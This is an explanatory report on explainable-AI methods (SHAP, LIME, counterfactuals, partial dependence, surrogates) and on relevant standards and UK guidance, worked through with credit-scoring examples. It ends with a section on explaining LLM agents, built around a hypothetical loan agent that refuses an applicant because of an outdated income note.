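According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, only Shapley values satisfy all four of these conditions. The contributions add up to the gap, interchangeable features get equal shares, features that make no difference get nothing, and the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the contributions for each. These conditions don't determine how to fill in the missing features. The *interventional* version draws them from all applicants, which can produce combinations no real applicant has, such as a tiny income and an enormous mortgage. The *observational* version draws them only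 from applicants who share the values it keeps. The two versions can give different answers when features are correlated, and both are called Shapley values.

**LIME** (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the area around one applicant. The software makes many altered copies of the application, gets the model's score for each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple model *g*, usually a linear one, to these weighted scores. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, who apply the method to credit data, write it as

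$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-\lVert z-x\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *z* is an altered copy, $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. LIME alters an image by dividing it into patches and blacking some out. Someone has to choose the width σ, which determines how large an area counts as "local". Because the copies are random, two runs can give different coefficients.

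**Counterfactual explanations** give a change that would have reversed the decision. If *c* is the decision and δ the change, the ideal version solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+\delta)\neq c(x)$$

For the logistic regression above, two fewer missed payments, four more years of history or €3,000 less debt would each be enough. Which change is smallest depends on the units. If debt is measured in thousands of euros, the changes are 2, 4 and 3, so the change in missed payments is the smallest. If debt is measured in tens of thousands, the €3,000 becomes 0.3, and the change in debt is the smallest. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, note that these methods depend heavily on how they measure distance and on assumptions about which features can change independently.

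### Three ways to summarise a model

**Partial dependence plots** show how the average score changes with one feature. To plot debt, an analyst sets everyone's debt to zero, leaves their other details alone and averages the scores, then repeats this with €1,000, €2,000 and so on:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(t, X_{\text{rest}})\big]$$

This is the quantity *v*(*J*) from SHAP's interventional version, with only one feature kept. Sovrano and colleagues point out that the method typically assumes that features are independent and can handle interactions between them poorly.

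A related plot, individual conditional expectation (ICE), shows a separate line for each applicant instead of one average line. Phillips and colleagues list ICE as both local and global, which seems right because each line describes one applicant and the whole set describes the model.

**Surrogate models** are simple imitations. The analyst runs many applications through the neural network and trains, for example, a small decision tree to reproduce its scores:

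$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2$$

The tree learns from the network's scores rather than from whether people repaid their loans, because its purpose is to describe the network, including its mistakes. LIME uses the same idea, but only for cases similar to one applicant's. The tree's match to the network needs to be checked separately, because where they disagree, the tree explains a decision the network didn't make.

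**Average absolute attributions** turn many local explanations into a global one. The analyst calculates SHAP values for a large sample of applicants, drops the minus signs and takes the average for each feature:

$$\bar\phi_j = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert\phi_j(x)\rvert$$

Averaging the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many decisions gives a ranking of features for the whole model. The signs are dropped because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel out. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) reports that scientists in many fields rank features this way and drop those with low averages. A variant of LIME instead selects a few local explanations to represent the model.

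### An example where the summary hides everything

Suppose a model uses only two features. One is whether the borrower repays monthly (*a* = +1) or quarterly (*a* = −1). The other is whether their income arrives monthly (*b* = +1) or quarterly (*b* = −1). All four combinations are equally common, and the score is

$$f = 0.5 + 0.3\,ab$$

Borrowers whose repayments match their income score 0.8, and the others score 0.2.

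| Repayments (*a*) | Income (*b*) | Score | Shapley value of *a* | Shapley value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly (+1) | Monthly (+1) | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Monthly (+1) | Quarterly (−1) | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Quarterly (−1) | Monthly (+1) | 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Quarterly (−1) | Quarterly (−1) | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

The partial dependence plot for repayments is flat. If everyone repays monthly, half of them have a matching income and half don't, so the average score is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if everyone repays quarterly. The repayment schedule therefore seems not to matter in the plot, although switching it changes every borrower's score by 0.6.

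The Shapley values do show an effect. For the borrower in the first row, the average score is 0.5 before the income or repayments are known. Learning about the repayments first changes it by zero. Learning about them after the income raises it from 0.5 to 0.8, a change of 0.3. The Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 0.15. For the borrower in the second row, the same calculation gives −0.15. Both borrowers repay monthly, but repaying monthly raised one's score and lowered the other's. Anyone who read only the first borrower's explanation and concluded that monthly repayments help would be wrong about half of all borrowers.

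The average absolute attribution is 0.15 for both features, which correctly suggests that the repayment schedule matters but does not show in which direction. An ICE plot would show the direction for each borrower, with lines rising for half of them and falling for the other half. The best linear surrogate predicts 0.5 for everyone, while a decision tree that splits on repayments and then on income reproduces the model exactly.

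LIME's result depends on the width σ. If its copies cover the four combinations equally and there is no complexity penalty, the coefficient of *a* for the first borrower is 0.29 when σ is 1, 0.14 when σ is 2 and 0.04 when σ is 4. As σ grows, the local explanation approaches the flat linear surrogate, so the choice of σ determines how local or global the explanation is.

Something similar may happen in real credit data. Pratama and Tseng trained a combination of five models on 32,581 loan applications. By average absolute SHAP value, income was the third most important of 17 features. But across 100 applicants, its contributions split almost evenly between positive and negative, with the more common sign appearing only 53% of the time. They attribute part of this to an interaction in which income raises the estimated risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise. That is possible, but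 the 53% alone doesn't demonstrate it, because a nearly even split can occur without any interaction. In the logistic regression above, debt has the same effect on everyone's *z*, yet its contribution is positive for people with less debt than average and negative for everyone else.

### What each kind can be used for

Finding the cause of an incorrect decision, one of the three objectives that ISO/IEC list, calls for a local explanation. A description of how the model typically works would not reveal that the document reader had misread one applicant's debt. Reviewers and applicants who want to appeal or reapply also need a local explanation.

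Checking that the system decides for the right reasons may require both local and global explanations. A local explanation can show that an applicant's district led to one refusal, and a global one can show whether districts matter generally. ETSI also mentions using explanation methods to find spurious patterns that a model has learned from its data and that lead it to wrong decisions. A flat partial dependence plot isn't enough to show that a model ignores a feature, because interactions can hide the feature's effect. If living in a certain district helped wealthy applicants and hurt poor ones, the plot could be flat even though the model treated people differently because of where they live.

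When an explanation is meant to give someone confidence in a system, the right kind of explanation depends on what that person is about to rely on. A judge needs a global explanation of a bail tool when deciding whether to adopt it and a local one when deciding how far to trust a particular defendant's score. A regulator who suspects that a bank mistreats self-employed people needs an explanation of the decisions about that group, which neither ISO/IEC definition clearly covers.

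### What an attribution doesn't imply

People often use local explanations to predict what would happen if something changed. An applicant whose letter lists credit history as a positive contribution may expect a longer history to raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that such predictions can be no better than guessing.

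Their result covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate effects, each feature's contribution depends only on that feature's effect.

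Suppose a model's score depends only on years of credit history, and an applicant with 12 years scores 0.85 when the average is 0.70. Completeness requires the contribution of credit history to be +0.15. This tells the applicant that their score is above average, but not whether a longer history would raise or lower it. A longer history would lower the score if, for example, scores peak at 10 years and then decline.

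Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to many features. For any contribution and any behaviour of the model near the applicant, a sufficiently flexible type of model includes a model with both. Suppose someone uses the contribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as "more of this feature raises the score" and "more of it lowers the score". In the worst case over all models that fit each hypothesis, the person's chance of being right under the first and their chance under the second add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

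The theorem applies only if the model type can represent fairly simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can, and the average includes some people outside the range of changes the user is interested in. It does not apply to linear models. In the logistic regression, an applicant with no missed payments gets a contribution of +0.18 from that feature, even though more missed payments would lower the score. But someone who knows that the model is linear and what the average is can recover the true coefficient by dividing the contribution by the applicant's distance from the average.

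A worst case over all possible models may not describe the ones that banks train, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained models on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 examples. They varied one feature at a time, by up to 10% of its range in either direction, to find its true effect, and then checked whether the attributions predicted it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both on whether to raise or lower a feature and on whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and two methods based on gradients (the slope of the model at the example) could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

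These mistakes could affect important decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain clinical trial eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that a value near zero doesn't generally support this conclusion. Instead of using attributions, they propose querying the model directly, for example by resubmitting an application with less debt.

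Later work extends the result. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to individual features fail even for extremely simple functions if some of the features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid the problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which fixing one feature guarantees the prediction, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero. In ISO/IEC's terms, the feature would be a complete justification for the prediction, but someone reading the SHAP values would think it was irrelevant.

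Averaging over many applicants doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a model whose output clearly depends on a feature, although the feature's SHAP value is zero for every point in the data. This can happen because SHAP fills in missing features with other people's values and so tests the model on combinations that never occur. The model's behaviour on those combinations can cancel out the real effect. Their simple remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values. They proved that if a feature's SHAP values are then small on average, dropping the feature has little effect on the model's predictions.

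### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues ask more generally what someone learns from an explanation that they couldn't learn from the prediction alone. They start with all the models that, as far as the applicant knows, the bank might be using. The score of 0.74 rules out every model that would have given a different score, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation *informative* if it narrows down how the model could treat a random sample of other applicants.

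By this test, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can match the explanation and still treat everyone in the sample in any way. They become informative if the applicant knows that the tree has limited depth. Knowing the model's form can help in the same way. Suppose a borrower in the repayment example, whose repayments and income are both monthly, knows that the score has the form 0.5 + *r·a* + *s·ab*. From their score of 0.8, they can work out that *r* and *s* add up to 0.3, but not how much comes from each. The Shapley value of *b* is half of *s*, so a value of 0.15 implies that *s* is 0.3 and *r* is 0. The borrower can now work out everyone else's score, which they could not do from the prediction alone.

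How much an applicant learns from a counterfactual depends on whether the change is really the smallest one. If the bank guarantees this, the applicant knows that every smaller change would also have led to a refusal. If the bank says only that *some* change would have worked, the applicant learns only about one imaginary application. Practical tools usually give this weaker kind of explanation, because they search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Even with the guarantee, a letter saying that €3,000 less debt would have been enough does not imply that €4,000 less would also be enough, because the model's score could fall as debt falls further. The bank could rule this out by building a model whose score never falls when debt falls, and telling applicants so.

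Günther and colleagues prove that when a model can be arbitrarily complex and one SHAP explanation or weak counterfactual is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. This limits what a regulator could conclude with certainty from many refusal letters. But Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models much less *likely*, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging or exploring data. Their results cover only tabular data, not language models.

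### Methods that disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered this in their daily work. More recent studies of credit data show that the methods still disagree.

Pratama and Tseng compared global feature rankings from SHAP and LIME for the same model. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but the methods ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relationship). The two rankings had only one of their top three features in common, and LIME's most important feature came eleventh under SHAP. If the bank's letters named the top three factors, their content would depend heavily on whether the bank used SHAP or LIME.

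*XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME and two versions of SHAP on a German credit dataset. The methods showed similar patterns for the loan's duration, its amount and the status of the applicant's checking account, but they sometimes disagreed on the size or even the direction of a feature's effect. The study treats agreement as evidence that an explanation isn't an artefact of one method, but not as proof that it is correct. That seems reasonable, but SHAP and LIME both test the model on altered applications, so they could share an error.

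Explanation methods can disagree and all be correct, because they measure different things. In the repayment example, SHAP gives 0.15, LIME gives anything from almost 0 to 0.3, and the partial dependence plot shows no effect. These differences become a problem when a bank presents any one result as "the importance" of a feature without saying what the method measured.

Preparing the data differently can also change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact numbers with broad categories, as a bank might replace a debt of €12,000 with "medium". With three categories, about 5% of the total SHAP attribution typically shifted, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more categories, LIME's results changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. The top three features stayed the same throughout.

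Explanations can also differ because the models differ, even if the models make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used SHAP to compare such pairs of models on 20 datasets. The two models' top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons and had none in common in 8.0%. Repeated runs on the same model and input gave identical values, so the differences came from the models, not the method. In a related case, Pratama and Tseng found that a previous default was one of the strongest signs of risk in a logistic regression but ranked sixteenth out of 17 in their combined model. They argue that the loan's grade, which already reflects the applicant's credit record, had taken its place. A letter based on the combined model would therefore not mention the default, even though the default influenced the decision through the grade.

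*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that part of this problem has no solution. Suppose a bank can choose between two equally good models, one relying mainly on salary and the other on monthly deposits, which are nearly the same thing. A faithful ranking puts salary first for one model and deposits first for the other, a stable ranking gives the same order for both, and a complete ranking always puts one factor above the other. No ranking can be all three, and the paper gives a four-line proof of this, with a version checked by computer. Giving up completeness probably harms an applicant the least. The bank could treat salary and deposits as one factor, "income", much as *Sum-of-Parts* recommends attributing predictions to groups of correlated features.

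## Explaining a model or the system around it

SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots explain how a model scores applicants. An applicant the bank turns down wants to know why, and the score is only part of the answer. The outcome also depends on the document reader, the threshold and the policy rules, which are all outside the scoring model.

Explanations therefore differ in a second way. "Local" and "global" describe how many decisions an explanation covers, but an explanation can also have different objects. A *model-level* explanation accounts for the output of one trained component, while a *system-level* explanation accounts for what the whole product did. Either can be local or global, as in these examples from the bank's loan software:

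| | One decision | Decisions in general |
|---|---|---|
| **Scoring model** | The applicant scored 0.74, mainly because of five missed payments. | Each missed payment lowers an applicant's score. |
| **Loan system** | The document reader found five missed payments in the bank statements, the model gave a score of 0.74, and the software refused the loan because the threshold is 0.80. | The software refuses anyone who is under 18 or scores below 0.80, and a reviewer can overturn the result. |

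A full system-level explanation usually contains a model-level one, because explaining the refusal requires explaining the 0.74. But a model-level explanation can be complete without covering anything that happened before or after the model ran.

### What TS 6254 has words for

The bottom row of the table has no official name. ISO/IEC treat explainability as a property of a system but define "local" and "global" in terms of model predictions. Their 30 defined terms include neither "model-level" nor "system-level".

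Their other definitions do cover more than the model. A *decision* is what the system produces to fulfil its task, so in the loan example the decision is the refusal, not the score. The *decision process* is the set of steps and criteria that lead to it, and according to a note, the system's models can contain this process "in part or in whole". If they contain only part of it, the rest must be elsewhere, such as in the threshold or the policy rules. The definition of a *cause* includes the presence or absence of a step in this process. Another note attributes a system's behaviour to its models "or to their interplay", which covers a document reader passing a wrong figure to a scoring model. It is less clear whether this wording covers the interplay between a scoring model and a handwritten rule, since the rule isn't a model.

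TS 6254 therefore has the concepts needed to describe a system-level explanation but no term for one. A supplier could promise "local and global explanations as defined in TS 6254" and deliver only SHAP values for the scoring model. A buyer who wants more should ask for explanations of the system's *decisions*, which is a defined term.

The vocabulary for opacity has a similar gap. ISO/IEC define an opaque box as a system or model that lacks intrinsic interpretability, but they define intrinsic interpretability as a property of models only. Suppose the bank combines a short points table with 400 policy rules from three suppliers. Every part is readable, but probably nobody could predict what the whole system will do. TS 6254 has no obvious term for such a system.

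### A misread payslip

Suppose the bank also offers a smaller loan. The software for this loan uses the same document reader, but the threshold is 0.60 and the scoring model includes monthly income. An applicant who earns €5,200 a month uploads a payslip. The reader drops the last digit and passes on an income of €520. The model gives a score of 0.46, so the software refuses the loan.

An analyst now explains the score. Suppose the model is a logistic regression in which each €1,000 of monthly income adds 0.25 to the weighted sum *z*, and the average applicant earns €3,000. The contribution of income is

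$$0.25 \times (0.52 - 3.00) = -0.62$$

If no other feature has a larger negative contribution, the bank will probably write that the applicant's income is too low. This correctly describes the model, which lowered the score because it received a low income figure, but it is misleading about the system, because the applicant earns far more than average. With the correct figure, the contribution would have been +0.55 and the score 0.73, and the software would have approved the loan.

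Better explanations of the model wouldn't reveal the mistake. Testing the model wouldn't either, because it is right to give a low score to someone who earns €520 a month. ISO/IEC hint at the problem in a note to their definition of a feature-based explanation, pointing out that a model's input features may differ from what the user entered because the input can pass through several layers of processing first.

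The wording of the letter determines whether the applicant can find the mistake. "Your income is too low" gives them little to go on, because they don't know what the bank considers low. A counterfactual might be worse. If the letter says that €2,280 more a month would have been enough, the applicant will add this to their real income and conclude that the bank wants almost €7,500. If it reports the same calculation by saying that a monthly income of €2,800 would have been enough, they will see at once that something is wrong. The simplest solution, which requires no explanation method, is to state the figure and its source: "We used a monthly income of €520, from your March payslip."

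The system might also have caught the mistake itself. Phillips and colleagues propose that a system should identify cases where its answers aren't reliable. Here the unreliable answer came from the reader, which would have to pass on its confidence along with the number so that the software could send doubtful payslips to a person. Otherwise, the scoring model would treat a doubtful 520 the same as a certain one.

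### A refusal the model had no part in

Another applicant for the smaller loan scores 0.71, well above the threshold. However, the software also applies a policy rule that excludes anyone who has lived in the country for less than a year, and this applicant arrived eight months ago. The software therefore refuses the loan, even though length of residence isn't an input to the scoring model.

Any model-level explanation of this case can only explain a score that was high enough. SHAP assigns contributions only to the model's features, so it can't assign one to residence. Suppose the bank's letters automatically list the features with the most negative contributions, and this applicant's letter lists a short credit history first. The short history did lower the score, but it had nothing to do with the refusal. The applicant might wait three years to build a longer history when they could have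 reapplied successfully in four months.

Global explanations of the model also miss what the rest of the system does. If a regulator asks whether the bank disadvantages recent arrivals, an analyst who examines only the model will find that it doesn't use length of residence, even though the system refuses every recent arrival.

Some applicants fail both the score threshold and the residence requirement. Someone with a score of 0.46 and eight months' residence could raise their income enough to pass the threshold and still be refused. A counterfactual explanation of the model alone would have led them to expect approval.

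Some notation makes the difference precise. Let *r* be the document reader, *f* the scoring model, *t* the threshold and *k* the policy rules, with *k*(*x*) = 1 if application *x* passes them all. Leaving out the human reviewer, the system approves an application, *D*(*x*) = 1, under this condition:

$$D(x) = 1 \iff f(r(x)) \ge t \ \text{ and } \ k(x) = 1$$

A model-level explanation describes *f* at the point *r*(*x*). In the misread payslip case, *r*(*x*) was wrong, and in the recent arrival case, *k*(*x*) was 0. A system-level explanation has to describe *D* at *x*.

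### Applying the methods to the whole system

Many post hoc methods need only inputs and outputs, so an analyst could in principle apply them to *D* instead of *f*. This works well for the residence rule. If the analyst resubmits the application with 13 months of residence instead of eight, the refusal becomes an approval.

The payslip is harder to analyze because the system's input is an image. SHAP replaces missing features with other people's values, but a photographed payslip has no "income" field to replace. The analyst could instead retype the payslip in a different layout and submit it again. If the software now approves the loan, the error is in the component that reads the payslip, since the income hasn't changed.

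The system's output is also less informative than the model's. A change that raises the score from 0.50 to 0.58 makes no difference to a yes-or-no decision, so an analyst who sees only decisions will miss it. And if the system's decisions go to a human reviewer, the analyst can't ask the reviewer to judge thousands of altered copies of one application.

It is often easier to record what each component passes to the next, then change these values one at a time. Replacing 520 with 5,200 reverses the first refusal, and switching off the residence rule reverses the second. Each test identifies the component responsible. Removing a part to see what changes is called *ablation*, and ISO/IEC list it among their methods of empirical analysis. But the bank can run these tests on a past decision only if it kept the intermediate values.

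### Information about each level

ISO/IEC 12792, the standard on transparency, does separate the system level from the model level. In CEN/CLC's edition, the system-level part covers intended purposes, recommended and precluded uses, expected inputs and outputs, logging, and "system decomposition". The model-level part covers the processing a model performs, the features it extracts from its input, and its dependence on other models. If the bank had documented its software this way, an assessor could learn that the scoring model depends on the document reader, so a misread payslip could cause a refusal. The assessor still couldn't tell from this documentation that a misread payslip had caused this particular refusal.

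The standard also allows organisations to document a system in modules. Suppose the bank's supplier built the document reader from an open-source model. The supplier can refer to the original developer's documentation of the model and write its own for the complete system. It can also discard the developer's advice on recommended and precluded uses if it considers it irrelevant to the new system. This avoids a lot of duplication, but the supplier could leave out important warnings. If the developer had warned that the model drops digits in certain payslip layouts, someone at the supplier would have to recognise that this matters for loans.

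Phillips and colleagues make a different distinction, between explanations of a system's *output* and explanations of its *process*. In their loan application example, the output is "approved or denied", so an accurate explanation of the second applicant's output has to mention the residence rule. Their notion of process includes the design and workflow of the system. It doesn't correspond exactly to the system level, because it also includes how the bank trained its scoring model.

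### Six types of explanation in UK guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote guidance on this subject with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* separates process-based explanations, which show that an organisation followed good practice in designing and using its system, from outcome-based explanations, which clarify a particular decision. It also describes six types of explanation. The right-hand column applies them to the bank.

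| Type | What the refused applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system reached this result |
| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and who can review the refusal |
| Data | Which data the system used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | What the bank does to avoid bias, and whether it treated the applicant equitably |
| Safety and performance | What the bank does to make the system accurate, secure and reliable |
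| Impact | How the bank monitors the effects of its decisions on people and society |

Most types of explanation have a process-based and an outcome-based version. The ICO acknowledges that responsibility explanations are, strictly speaking, entirely process-based, but it still wants applicants to know how to request a human review.

Of the documents discussed here, this guidance deals best with the misread payslip. An outcome-based data explanation states which input data were used for the specific decision and where they came from. The ICO includes this so that people can challenge incorrect data. The rationale explanation should cover how the system's components turned inputs into outputs, which would include the residence rule.

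Where a person is meaningfully involved in a decision, the ICO also wants the organisation to explain how and why that person reached their judgement with the AI's help. In the bank example, an explanation of the software alone would omit the reviewer's reasons for letting a refusal stand.

The guidance is still available but may not last in its present form. The ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* says that the guidance describes good practice and "is not a statutory code of practice". The landing page, the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, says the guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The ICO (2026) consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decision-making from 31 March to 29 May. It is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory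 Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Documentation first, then logs

ETSI divides explicability into two stages. *Static explicability* comes from documenting the system's purpose, data sources and liability. *Run-time explicability* comes from evidence that the system collects while it operates. The first stage is a prerequisite for the second. This order makes sense because a log entry such as "reader output: 520" means little to someone who doesn't know what the reader is for or where its output goes.

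The static documentation has to describe the current system. ETSI's example is a garden camera that uses AI to tell badgers from cats and dogs. If its designers add a component that analyses how animals walk, they have to update the documentation. Another example is a voice assistant, which seems like a single AI to its user but has separate AI functions for recognising speech, parsing commands, speaking replies and presenting search results.

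The documentation must also list the events that the system logs at run time. Besides the trigger, which is mandatory, ETSI recommend that each record include the time, the software versions and hardware involved, and the data with their supply chain. A record of the first refusal might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:07 UTC, 12 March |
| Software | Document reader 2.3, scoring model 5.1 |
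| Hardware | Server 8 |
| Data | Payslip file from applicant; monthly income read as 520 |
| Trigger | Score of 0.46, below the threshold of 0.60 |

With this record and the payslip, an engineer could find the mistake in a minute. But ETSI don't require a record of every decision. They say that detailed records could overload systems that make decisions very quickly, and that the goal is a clear rationale for a decision, not a full evidential record. A bank could therefore decide to log only crashes and overturned refusals. It would then have no record of the misread payslip, because the software would not have detected an error. Overload is hardly a concern for loans, because applications arrive slowly enough for a bank to log every decision.

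ETSI also require the designer to publish the expected accuracy of the *system*, preferably as precision and recall. In the loan example, recall is the share of applicants who would repay that the system approves. Suppose 1,000 such people apply, and the scoring model would approve 900 of them given the correct figures. If the document reader drops a digit for 30 of those 900 and the model then refuses them, the system's recall is 87%, but testing the model on clean data would show 90%.

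### Do records explain anything?

Documentation and logs usually make explanation possible without being explanations themselves. The record above contains the facts an explanation needs, but it doesn't show that the reader dropped a digit or that the applicant would otherwise have got the loan. To find that out, someone has to compare the 520 with the payslip and then run the model again with the correct figure.

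A log can sometimes explain a decision, depending on which component determined the outcome. If the log for the recent arrival reads "refused: less than 12 months' residence", that line is the whole reason, and the bank could copy it into the letter. This works because a policy rule's criterion is already written in words. A neural network has no such written criterion, so a log of its inputs and score doesn't explain the score, however detailed the log is.

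The audience matters too. An engineer who reads the log and works out what happened has what ISO/IEC call an interpretation, although nobody wrote an explanation. The same log is almost no help to applicants, who can't see it and probably couldn't use it.

Documentation describes how the system is supposed to work, so it is weaker evidence than logs about any single decision. The bank's documents would describe the reader as extracting the applicant's income from the payslip, which it failed to do. Good records are therefore necessary for most system-level explanations, but a bank that has them must still produce the explanation.

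### Agents built on language models

The distinction matters more for AI agents. An agent uses a large language model to choose an action, such as searching a database, then uses the result to choose the next one, until it finishes its task. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe the language model as the core of a larger system with memory, tools and a feedback loop. Some systems have several specialised agents that share a memory and divide the work. Zhu and colleagues argue that methods developed for static models are poorly suited to agentic systems, partly because a small early error can affect every later step that depends on it.

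Suppose the bank hands its small loans to an agent, which processes the application with the misread payslip as follows:

1. The agent sends the payslip to the document reader, gets 520, and saves this in its notes.
2. The figure looks low, so the agent asks the applicant for another payslip.
3. The applicant sends one, and the reader correctly returns 5,200.
4. The agent requests a credit report and looks up the policy rules.
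5. The agent calls the scoring model with the income from its notes, which is still 520, and gets a score of 0.46.
6. The agent writes a letter refusing the loan because of low income.

A local explanation of the scoring model would again give low income as the reason, and an explanation of the letter would give the score. Each would be correct about the model it describes. But the agent's mistake was never updating its notes after step 3, and someone can see this only by comparing steps that are far apart.

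ISO/IEC's terms fit this case badly. The run produced one decision but involved two predictions by the document reader, one by the scoring model and many by the language model. Since a local explanation covers a single model prediction, an explanation of the whole run isn't local, even though it concerns only one applicant. A set of local explanations, one for each prediction, wouldn't explain the refusal.

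In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) propose explaining the agent's whole *trajectory*, which is everything that happens from its first step to its last. Each step *t* consists of the agent's internal state $s_t$ (such as its notes), the action $a_t$ it takes, and the observation $o_t$ it gets back. In the loan run, the observation at step 3 was 5,200, but the state at step 5 still contained 520.

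They tested how well older methods carry over. They started with an ordinary classification task, deciding whether job adverts were for IT jobs. Feature rankings stayed fairly stable when they altered the text slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a neural network. They then studied an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model checked the log of each run for six kinds of error, without being told whether the run had succeeded. Failing to track the state of the task, which is the loan agent's mistake, appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 38% of the runs with this error and 74% of those without it.

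These figures show an association, and harder tasks might cause both the error and the failure. They also come from o4-mini, a model from 2025, so current agents probably fail less often. A second test, on web research tasks, provides little evidence because only two of its 33 runs succeeded. The log check did provide a diagnosis for each run, which the feature rankings couldn't.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches. They recorded which of the six errors each airline run contained, trained a logistic regression to predict success from these features, and calculated SHAP values. Mistakes in calling tools ranked third by average absolute SHAP value, almost level with failure to track the state. Yet tool mistakes were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because agents that attempt more complicated actions make more small, recoverable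 errors. The ranking doesn't show this because it ignores the signs of the SHAP values. The SHAP values explain the logistic regression's predictions, so they don't identify what went wrong in any particular run.

Another approach is to look for the parts of a run that led to a particular action. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) treats this as a ranking problem, where the candidates include user messages, tool interactions, retrieved information, memory and system instructions. This resembles feature attribution, with parts of the run in place of input features. For the refused loan, a good ranking would put the outdated note near the top, but it might leave out the corrected payslip because the payslip had no effect on the decision. The applicant needs to know that the payslip had no effect, so an explanation of an agent sometimes has to include what the agent ignored.

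### From an agent's log to an explanation

A log of an agent's run can be very long, and an obvious solution is to give it to a language model and ask for a summary. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, compared this with a more structured method. Their software first splits the agent's goal into separate requirements, such as "confirm that the applicant has lived here for a year". For each requirement at each step, it records:

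- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled
- whether the agent's own notes or tool requests support it
- whether anything a tool returned supports it

A language model proposes these entries, each with a pointer to the place in the log that supports it, and ordinary code rejects entries whose pointers fail verification. The code then labels each combination. If the loan agent refused someone for short residence without looking up when they arrived, the label would be "ungrounded". If a tool had confirmed the date but the agent kept asking for it, the label would be "missed external evidence". Finally, a language model writes a short account using only the labelled report.

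For 32 runs, a human annotator built the same kind of report directly from the log. The structured method matched 82% of the annotator's entries on average, under a strict rule that counted any discrepancy as an error. When a language model filled in the whole report in one go, it matched 6%. People also rated the written accounts. When a language model was simply asked to explain the log, raters judged 46% of its accounts unfaithful. The failures weren't obvious from the writing, and 73% of the model's accounts got a positive rating for completeness.

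This is good evidence that a detailed log isn't enough for a good explanation, even with a language model to read it. The size of the gap is less certain, because the human comparison covered only 12 questions, all of them question-answering tasks, and a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote every version. A stronger model might summarise logs much more faithfully. Automated checking may not settle this, because a language model judging overall quality approved 83% of the simple summaries, while people approved only 22% of them.

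The structured method might also miss the loan agent's mistake. Its labels show whether evidence for a requirement exists, but no label marks a conflict between two pieces of evidence. The run contains one income figure in the agent's notes and another from the document reader, so the requirement "find the applicant's income" could count as fully supported. Vineis and colleagues don't claim to assess whether the agent's final answer is correct, and they stress that their method can explain only what the log contains.

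Regulators are now asking what an agent's log should contain. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reported that the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents by 20 November 2026, with logging as one of six themes. The answers will feed into the statutory code.

Chaduvula and colleagues suggest bundling the explanation with the evidence behind it and a check on its reliability. For the refused loan, these could be the letter, the log of the run, and the result of rerunning the agent from step 5 with the income corrected to 5,200. If the agent now approves the loan, the outdated note caused the refusal.

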